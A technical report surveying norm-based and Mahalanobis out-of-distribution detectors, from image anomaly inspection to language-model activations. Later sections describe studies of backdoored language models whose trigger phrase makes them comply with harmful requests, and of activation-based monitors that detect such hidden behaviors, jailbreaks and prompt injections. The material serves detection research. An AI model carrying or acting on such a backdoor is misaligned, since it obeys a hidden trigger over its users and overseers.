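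A two-sided version can detect both kinds of shift by measuring how far the standardized norm is from its typical ID value of about √d. This can work in wide layers because Gaussian vectors there hardly vary in length. It would flag both the narrow group in 900 dimensions and the vector of zeros in the ten-class example, but it is somewhat less accurate than a one-sided version when OOD scores shift only upward.

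### Diagonal and full covariance on the same features

Rippel and colleagues compared the plain distance from the mean, the standardized norm and the full Mahalanobis distance on the same features. They tested on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of normal and defective items in 15 categories. For each category, they ran normal photographs through EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, averaged each channel over positions, and computed the statistics separately at nine levels of the network. The table gives average AUROCs for four of these levels.

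| Level | Distance from the mean | Standardized norm | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.516 | 0.603 |
| 5 | 0.626 | 0.661 | 0.821 |
| 7 | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.967 |
| 9 | 0.833 | 0.878 | 0.931 |

Standardizing helped at all nine levels, but usually not by much. At level 7, it raised the AUROC by 0.022, while adding the correlations raised it by another 0.116. The averages for the two simpler scores have standard errors of about 0.04 at that level, so the gain from standardizing is small compared with the variation between categories and repeated runs.

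Rippel and colleagues also looked at the principal components of the features, which are weighted combinations of units. They found that the components that varied least on normal images were crucial for finding defects. The standardized norm would miss much of the information in these components. With the two correlated units, for example, each unit varies a lot but their difference hardly varies, and only a covariance matrix records that.

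This is good evidence that correlations matter for finding subtle defects. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of OOD input, and the experiment avoids the problem of multiple classes because each category has its own mean. Such direct comparisons seem to be rare. Later work on industrial inspection has mostly kept the covariances. For example, *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) rescales features with a single estimated covariance matrix before a nearest-neighbor search.

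Linderman and colleagues estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class and found that full matrices can overfit high-dimensional features even when the classes share information, so they also developed a diagonal version. The full matrix can also be slow to estimate. In the Covid-19 study, this took at most a few minutes for 10,000 features, but the time rose abruptly beyond that.

### When the stored statistics mislead

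Units that are almost never active cause the most obvious problem, because their contribution to the score can depend on a single reference input. Suppose a unit has the value 1 on one in 10,000 ID inputs and 0 on the rest. A reference sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no active case, which gives a standard deviation of zero. If the experimenter replaces that zero with one, as Saghir does, the unit adds 1 to the squared score of an input that activates it. If the sample contains one active case, the standard deviation is about 0.03 and the unit adds about 1,000.

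Rippel and colleagues found that the standardized norm often failed with ResNets because some units were zero on all normal images after the ReLU, so their standard deviation was also zero. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents the worst cases, but it is another setting that the experimenter has to choose and report.

Heavy tails have the opposite effect, because a few extreme reference values make a unit look more variable than it usually is. If 999 values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and one more value is 100, the standard deviation of all 1,000 is 3.3. A later value of 5 is then only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes a related problem with the full Mahalanobis distance, in which outliers toward the OOD inputs make those inputs seem closer to normal. Replacing the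 mean and standard deviation with the median and a range between percentiles would reduce the influence of outliers.

The standardized norm needs far less reference data than the full distance. With 200 inputs, the standard deviation of a normally distributed unit has a typical error of about 5%. A covariance matrix for 2,048 units isn't even invertible with so few inputs. One solution is shrinkage, which Rippel and colleagues use. It mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

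(1 − ρ) × estimated covariance + ρ × average variance × identity

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and a standard formula sets it from the data. Complete shrinkage (ρ = 1) gives the plain distance from the mean, because the identity matrix treats all units alike. Shrinking completely toward the diagonal of the estimated matrix would give the standardized norm instead.

Small samples also make new ID inputs look stranger than the reference inputs. For independent, normally distributed units and n reference inputs, the average squared score of new ID inputs is

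d × (n + 1) / (n − 3)

With 2,048 units, new normal inputs have an average squared score of about 2,090 when there are 200 reference inputs and 2,530 when there are 20, while the reference inputs average 2,048. Individual squared scores typically vary by only about 64 around their average, so a threshold based on the scores of the same 20 reference inputs would reject nearly all new normal inputs. An AUROC that uses the reference inputs as its ID group is also too high, so the evaluator needs separate ID inputs for the threshold and the test.

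Rippel and colleagues also tested a threshold derived from the chi-squared distribution, which the squared Mahalanobis distance follows when features are normally distributed. This distribution gives a threshold for any chosen false alarm rate. With nine units and a rate of 5%, the threshold is 16.9. The calculation doesn't apply to the standardized norm if the units are correlated. In the extreme case where all nine units have the same value, 17% of normal inputs would exceed that threshold instead of 5%.

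The statistics may also describe the wrong population. Batch-normalization layers in a network trained on ImageNet store statistics for ImageNet photographs, but a factory that uses the network to inspect its products needs statistics for intact products. If the products' average activation differs from the stored mean by half a standard deviation in each of 2,048 units, this shift adds 512 to the average squared score. A threshold set on ImageNet data would then reject most intact products, unless their features varied much less than those of ImageNet photographs.

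### Earlier scores from per-unit statistics

Meegahapola and colleagues used an earlier score of this kind. They stored a mean and standard deviation for every unit and class, using only correctly classified training images. They standardized a new input's activations with each class's statistics, averaged the results over all units, and chose the class with the lowest average.

The formula averages signed values, so deviations in opposite directions cancel. For example, two units at +3 and −3 standard deviations average to zero, while their standardized norm is 4.2. The rule still classified handwritten digits with 98.3% to 99.2% accuracy for three networks, compared with 99.0% to 99.6% for the networks' ordinary output. On CIFAR-10, it matched the ordinary output for one network but was 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate for two others.

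For OOD detection, Meegahapola and colleagues used a different score, which compares the relative sizes of the activations with a class average. It rejected 97.7% of clothing images and 15.4% of digits, while a threshold on the softmax probability rejected 79.8% and 0.7%. The rejection rates for clothing aren't directly comparable because the two methods rejected such different shares of the digits. The experiment provides no direct evidence about z-scores as a detector.

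In *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021) average each channel's activations over all positions and images in a batch, then subtract the training mean stored in the batch-normalization layer. Their simplest score is the average size of these differences. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, it separated batches of four CIFAR-10 images from batches of four house-number images with an AUROC of 0.999. An untrained network failed to separate the two datasets even with batches of eight.

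The identity for center and spread suggests why batches help. Averaging B independent inputs divides the variance by B but leaves the displacement unchanged. The average squared score of a batch mean is therefore the squared displacement plus the total variance divided by B. For the example with nine units, this gives:

| Batch size | ID average | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
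| 100 | 0.09 | 1.06 |

The OOD group scores as more normal than the in-distribution group when inputs are scored one at a time, but not when they are scored in batches of four. The calculation applies only roughly to Dong and colleagues' score, which adds absolute differences and doesn't divide by the standard deviations. Batches help only if their inputs come from the same source, since a single OOD input among 99 normal ones would hardly move the average.

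For single images, Dong and colleagues train a small classifier on the channel differences, usually with OOD examples, so the method is no longer parameter-free. With differences in channel means, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.954. Differences in standard deviation gave 0.953, and using both gave 0.956. The spread of the activations was about as informative as their average, but the standardized norm doesn't distinguish between changes in the two.

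In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replace the mean and standard deviation with a minimum and maximum. They divide the training images of each class into clusters and record the range of every monitored value in each cluster. A new input's score is the number of its values that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) had already compared ranges with means and variances as ways of measuring deviations.

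Counting out-of-range values limits how much rarely active units can distort the score, because each value adds at most 1, however far outside its range it falls. The next table compares the average AUROCs of the count, the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbor distance on ResNets.

| ID data | OOD sets | Bounding boxes | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
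| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.945 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.907 | 0.842 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.775 | 0.587 | 0.802 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.918 | 0.743 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.755 | 0.554 | 0.711 |

The boxes beat the Mahalanobis distance everywhere, although they don't use covariances. On the CIFAR sets, they did so even with the penultimate features alone. Correlations may still matter, since many small boxes can follow the shape of correlated data much better than one large box can. With 5,000 training images per class, the method makes about 70 clusters in each, so it stores far more numbers than the standardized norm does. Part of the advantage may come from removing the norm, because Yahiaoui and colleagues first divide the penultimate features by their length, and their main comparison doesn't include Mahalanobis++.

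## Whether the norm says anything in language models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the raw or z-scored norm detects unfamiliar prompts in a language model, although one may exist in an appendix or under another name. The closest experiments measure distances between summaries of the activations, differences between two models, or artificial activations. In several of them, the score works on only some kinds of text or varies with something irrelevant, such as text length.

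### One vector per token

A language model splits its input into tokens and keeps one vector for each. These vectors form the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. The update combines the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. An image classifier's last hidden layer gives one vector per image, but a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model gives 1,600, each with its own norm.

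Because each layer adds to the stream, norms generally grow with depth, as Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. This growth matters when a score sums norms from several layers without z-scoring them first. If norms grow by 10% per layer, they are about 17 times as large after 30 layers, and the sum mostly reflects the later layers. A score from one layer avoids this problem because familiar and unfamiliar prompts both pass through the same number of layers.

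A few entries of the vectors are also far larger than the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces these "massive activations" to the feed-forward block of the first layer in all the models it examines. Most of those in later layers are copies carried forward by the residual stream, and the others keep a fixed size in particular channels, whatever the input.

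A massive activation can dominate the raw norm, a problem the standardized norm avoids. Suppose one entry is 1,000 and the remaining entries have a combined length of 10 for familiar prompts and 12 for unfamiliar ones. The full norms are 1,000.05 and 1,000.07. If the large entry varies by 0.1% between prompts, that variation is about 45 times the difference between the familiar and unfamiliar norms.

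A token's norm can be huge because of its position rather than its content. Massive activations tend to occur at particular positions, often the first token. In Llama models, the first token acts as an "attention sink", which receives attention that other tokens don't use elsewhere. Finlayson and colleagues considered removing all the context around a token, but found that the token could then acquire a massive norm, so they kept the beginning-of-sequence token.

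When the first token has a much larger norm than the others, averaging norms over tokens turns the score into a measure of prompt length. For example, if the first token has a norm of 1,000 and every other token has a norm of 10, the average is 59.5 for a 20-token prompt and 19.9 for a 100-token prompt. Without the first token, both averages are 10.

### Where a normalization layer fixes the norm

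Each part of a transformer layer usually reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root of its mean squared entry and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain gᵢ:

outputᵢ = gᵢ × hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

The denominator equals ‖h‖₂/√d. Before the gains are applied, the output is √d × h/‖h‖₂, so its norm is √d for every input (64 in a model with 4,096 entries per vector). For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13), which has a norm of √2. A detector that uses this norm gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

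Implementations add a tiny constant to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero, so the resulting norm still depends slightly on the original norm. With a constant of 0.00001 and entries of typical size 1, the norm is 63.9997 instead of 64. An AUROC other than 0.5 at this point would come from that constant or from rounding.

The gains make the norm vary again, but only with the vector's direction. With gains of 1 and 2, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both start with a norm of 5 but end with norms of 2.42 and 2.04. LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the average entry first, and its output before the learned gain and bias has a norm of √d too.

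Other scores still work after normalization. The standardized norm varies with direction, and dividing each entry by its own standard deviation cancels the gains. A Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix also cancels the gains, as long as none is zero. Applied after RMSNorm, this distance gives the same result as Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ applied before RMSNorm, because RMSNorm and Mahalanobis++ both remove the activation's length. Experimenters who read activations after RMSNorm may not notice that they have discarded the norm.

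*EigenTrack* (2025), which uses activation statistics to look for hallucinations, describes modern language models as normalizing activations at every block. In the most common design, only the copy that the block reads is normalized, so the norm of the residual stream can vary. In older designs that normalize the stream after every addition, its norm is nearly fixed. Software may also return a model's "last hidden state" from after the final normalization layer, so a norm reported under that name could have been measured before or after normalization.

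The final normalization layer also weakens the argument that familiar inputs have long vectors because length makes a classifier more confident. In a language model that normalizes before its output weights, doubling the last residual-stream vector barely changes the next-token probabilities. The norm might still be useful for another reason, as it was in Park and colleagues' image networks with rescaled outputs.

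A vector's length affects how far later layers can change its direction. An update of length 5 at right angles to the vector turns it by 27 degrees if its length is 10, but by only 3 degrees if its length is 100.

The same caution applies to vision transformers, such as the one Park and colleagues tested. Averaging the patch vectors after normalization makes the norm vary again, but it then measures how closely the vectors align. Two vectors of length 64 have an average of length 64 if they point the same way and about 45 if they are at right angles. With n vectors all at right angles to each other, the length falls to 64/√n. In text, averaging over tokens would therefore be another way for the number of tokens to affect the score.

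### What averaging over tokens hides

Averaging the token vectors before scoring can remove the information a detector needs. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, illustrate this with sequences of two tokens, each a two-dimensional vector. Each ID sequence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD sequence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them.

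Taking the norm of each token first doesn't help in this example, because all four points have a norm of 1.41. Standardizing each entry doesn't help either, because both entries have the same mean and spread in both groups. A Mahalanobis distance on individual tokens would work, because the two entries of an ID token are nearly equal (their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14), while those of an OOD token differ by about 2.

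Hofmann and colleagues replace the average with learned weights that emphasize some tokens over others. They tested the method on a summarization model trained on BBC news articles, with other news, forum posts and dialogues as OOD inputs. The table gives averages over the OOD sets for summarization and translation, based on the vectors the model computes from its input.

| Detector | Summarization, AUROC | Summarization, FPR95 | Translation, AUROC | Translation, FPR95 |
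|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on the average token | 0.884 | 39.7% | 0.710 | 80.5% |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 4.7% | 0.748 | 75.3% |

The gain was largest on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are also news, where the AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.975. AP-OOD becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance when it has enough weight vectors and weights all tokens equally. Both methods also have the same number of parameters in the main comparison, so the result is good evidence that averaging loses information in summarization. However, AP-OOD isn't zero-parameter, because it trains its weights on 100,000 ID sequences, and the baselines include neither the norm nor the standardized norm.

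A detector can avoid averaging by using only the last token's activation, which in most language models is the only one that can depend on the whole prompt. The score then depends on how the prompt ends, so the prompts should all end in the same format.

### Text length can pass for unfamiliarity

Saghir tested several norm-like scores on text classification tasks, mostly with the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. In each task, the ID texts were harmless or ordinary, and the OOD texts were toxic conversations, attempts to bypass a model's safety training (jailbreaks), hate speech or spam. He decided in advance whether a high or low value of each score would indicate OOD text.

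The OOD texts were often much longer than the ID texts. Spam messages had 2.3 times as many tokens as normal messages on average, and jailbreak prompts had 3.3 times as many as harmless ones. To remove this difference, Saghir sorted the texts into groups by token count and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each group. He then computed the AUROC over all the selected texts.

One of the scores, Input-D²H, uses L2 lengths directly. It measures how far the token vectors lie from their average, and how far the average of the most attended tokens moves from one layer to the next. Low values count as OOD. Saghir adapted this score from a method for judging generated answers. A second score, Input-TV, is closer to the standardized norm. At each layer it averages the token vectors, standardizes every entry with ID statistics, squares the results and takes their L2 norm. The score is the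 average change in this norm between neighboring layers. The third score is Saghir's own distance, which summarizes each text in nine numbers.

| Score | Toxic chat | Jailbreak | Hate speech | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.919 → 0.530 |
| Input-TV | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.528 → 0.805 |
| Distance on nine features | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.379 → 0.395 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

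Each arrow leads from the AUROC on all texts to the AUROC after matching for length. Input-D²H seemed excellent at detecting spam across all texts, but it was close to chance among messages of similar length. Input-TV detected spam better after matching, because differences in length had hidden most of its success.

Only 30% of the spam texts had a counterpart of similar length, so the matched results apply only to those texts, not to spam in general. They are still the most relevant warning for anyone who tests a norm on prompts, because token count can affect a norm through massive activations, averaging and position.

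### Useful features with a backward distance

The nine numbers in Saghir's distance describe how a text's vectors change as they pass through the layers. Four measure how direction changes between neighboring layers, and a fifth measures how closely directions agree at one early layer. Two measure how much the vectors vary across tokens and how this variation changes with depth. The last two compare the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, one by direction and one by size.

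The score is not an activation norm. If every activation in the model doubled, seven of the nine features would stay the same because they depend on angles or on a ratio of lengths, and only the two measures of variation across tokens would double. The detector standardizes the nine features using ID texts and computes a single-mean Mahalanobis distance on this much smaller vector.

Saghir started with 21 candidate features, removed them one at a time, and kept the set that best separated the groups, in either direction, on labeled development texts. He then froze the features, classified texts with large distances as OOD, and tested the detector on held-out texts. The table gives the length-matched AUROCs from this test.

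| Score from the same nine features | Toxic chat | Jailbreak | Hate speech | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.457 | 0.657 | 0.444 | 0.742 |
| Standardized norm | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.445 | 0.678 |
| Linear classifier trained with labels | 0.656 | not tested | 0.644 | not tested |

On hate speech, the linear classifier shows that the features contain information that distinguishes the groups, yet the distance ranks the groups backward. The center of the hateful (OOD) texts is farther from the ID mean than the center of the normal texts, but the hateful texts vary less among themselves, and the smaller spread outweighs the shift. The standardized norm of the nine features does no better. On jailbreaks, the standardized norm falls below chance while the full distance is above chance, so correlations between the features matter there, although this comparison uses only 18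 texts per group.

To test whether spread causes the reversal, Saghir moved each OOD point toward or away from the center of the OOD group until that group had the same spread as the ID group, leaving the center and the ID points unchanged. For hate speech, this meant moving the points about 12% farther out, which raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. For toxic chat, the AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572. Spam varies more than normal messages, so its points moved inward, and the AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.636.

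Spread therefore improves the detector's ranking in some cases, including spam, and worsens it in others. The adjustment can't fix the detector in practice because it requires knowing which texts are OOD. It may also create combinations of features that no real text would produce.

Two other changes that need no labels helped only partly. The first was a two-sided score, which flags texts whose distances are rare among ID texts. In a separate comparison with slightly different features, it raised the AUROC on hate speech from 0.406 to 0.494, which removed the reversal but left detection at about chance, and it lowered the AUROC on spam from 0.831 to 0.691. The second was dividing the centered features by their length. This raised the AUROC on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, from 0.467 to 0.521, which is still not clearly above chance.

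The reversal appeared again in some new tests, with an AUROC of 0.467 (95% interval 0.448 to 0.487) on Civil Comments and 0.435 on a test with ironic tweets as OOD. Across five small models and four tasks, 19 of 20 AUROCs were on the same side of 0.5 as in the first model. But none of ten further evaluations produced a clear reversal. The distance worked moderately well on several of them, with 0.792 on encyclopedia topics, 0.711 on prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) and 0.687 on news topics. It fails on some text tasks but not others, and a user with only ID texts can't reliably predict which.

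A detector that ignores the norm did better on news topics, with an AUROC of 0.904 against 0.681 for the distance on the nine features in the same comparison. It averages the final-layer token vectors and measures the angle to the ten nearest ID texts. On toxic chat its AUROC was 0.302, much worse than chance, so removing the norm doesn't prevent reversals either.

### The norm of a difference between two models

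The closest published test of a plain L2 norm on prompts measures the length of a difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret phrase in the prompt sets off. Someone plants them while fine-tuning an existing model. With both the original and the fine-tuned model available, a natural score for a prompt is

‖h_fine-tuned − h_original‖₂

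This score has no trained weights beyond the two models. Zhong and Raghunathan measured it at the middle layer, just after the model had read the prompt. They found later layers less helpful, and they didn't use all tokens because massive activations would have distorted the result. They set the threshold 0.01 above the 98th percentile of the norm on 5,000 ordinary user prompts.

Each of the five models tested has a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests when the trigger phrase is present. The table shows how often the norm flagged a harmful request with and without the trigger.

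| Model | Flagged with trigger | Flagged without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, the norm flagged requests without the trigger more often than requests with it. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that fine-tuning had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger. Both behaviors make the activations differ from the original model's, and the length of the difference doesn't show which one caused it. Suppose refusal adds a difference of length 4 in one direction and the trigger adds one of length 3 in another. The norm then ranks the refused request as more unusual, although the directions separate the two cases perfectly.

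The paper's own method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights. It flags a prompt if its activations align with one of those directions more strongly or more weakly than on any earlier prompt. It caught 98.7% to 100% of the triggered requests while flagging less than 2% of ordinary prompts.

The norm was still informative. It flagged at most 1.8% of the ordinary prompts but 39% to 85% of the harmful requests without a trigger. For finding harmful requests of any kind, these results would be respectable for four of the five models, although harmful requests may also differ from ordinary ones in length and style. Zhong and Raghunathan call the method impractical for detecting backdoors, a narrower conclusion that the results support well.

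*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries to remove the unwanted part of the difference by training a copy of the original model on ordinary text to reproduce the suspect model's activations. The text contains no triggers, so the copy should learn the harmless changes and leave a large difference only where the hidden behavior occurs. This addresses the right problem but requires training a whole language model, so its score is far from parameter-free. The ordinary text would also need to include enough harmful requests, or the copy might not learn the refusals that caused problems for the plain norm.

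### Standardized and directional scores on prompts

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the standardized norm to the change in the last prompt token's vector from one layer to the next. It then z-scores the results from all layers and combines them with a covariance matrix.

Subtracting neighboring layers has the useful side effect of removing any massive activation, such as one of 1,000, that the residual stream carries unchanged from one layer to the next. The stated reason for standardizing is that the clearest signs of misbehavior appear in entries that hardly vary on clean prompts. The method monitors all layers because the ones that matter differ between model families. Backdoors show up in the middle layers of Llama-3 and the late layers of Gemma-2. The method also uses the correlations between layers, so we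 can't tell from its overall accuracy how well the standardized norm works alone.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) ignores the norm of a prompt's activation and measures its angle to a reference direction from normal prompts, flagging angles that are unusually small or large. One reason it gives is that norms grow with depth. This is a good reason not to compare raw norms across layers, but it doesn't show that the norm is uninformative within one layer.

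Distances that use a full covariance matrix have had some clear successes on language models. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained names from one set and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained names from another. The detector learned what was normal only from easy questions with names from the first set. It then had to detect when the model was using the unreliable rule on harder questions with new names.

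The Mahalanobis distance on residual-stream activations had an average AUROC of 0.871, the highest of the detectors that score one prompt at a time. It reached at least 0.988 on most datasets but did poorly on three. In one of these, a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. When the researchers measured the distance only along the directions in which normal activations varied most, the average fell to 0.796. This fits Rippel and colleagues' finding on images that the directions in which normal data vary little can matter most. The comparison didn't include the norm itself, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.871 needed a covariance matrix.

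The small size of Saghir's models may also have made detection harder. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compares detectors that learn only from safe text on six language models. On the models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best detectors came within about 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC of a linear classifier trained with labels. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, every detector scored below 0.80. The tasks differ from Saghir's, and his reversals persisted in a model with 4 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the reversals would disappear in much larger models.

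### Activations with a normal norm that are not natural

Finlayson and colleagues studied artificial activations that a norm can't recognize by design. They collected natural activations from ordinary documents and then made three kinds of imitation:

- **Norm-matched activations** point in random directions, with lengths drawn to have the same mean and variance as the natural norms.
- **Shuffled activations** take each entry from a different natural activation, which preserves the distribution of every entry but breaks the connections between entries.
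- **Gaussian activations** are random draws from a normal distribution with the natural mean and covariance matrix.

Each kind of imitation corresponds to one of the scores in this report. The raw norm can hardly separate the first kind from natural activations. Shuffled activations have the same average squared standardized norm as natural ones, because that average depends only on the means and variances of individual entries. Gaussian activations have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance from the natural mean as natural activations do.

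Finlayson and colleagues passed natural activations and imitations of them through one or more layers, then divided the output norm by the input norm. The norm of natural activations usually grew moderately, while that of shuffled and Gaussian imitations shrank at many layers. At the best layer, a threshold on this ratio separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo.

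To recognize norm-matched activations, they rotated each vector by different angles without changing its length and measured the growth again. A natural activation has a region of moderate growth around it, with much higher growth on either side, while a random direction has no such region. As the imitations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural activations, which suggests that the model gradually corrects them.

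A normal length therefore doesn't prove that an activation could have come from real text. The change in length across a layer can be informative even when the length itself is not, and measuring it requires no trained weights. Most of these measurements used single tokens without the surrounding text, although the growth pattern looked similar with the text in place. They also compared real activations with artificial ones. An unfamiliar prompt is still real text and produces real activations, so its norms may grow just as those of a familiar prompt do.
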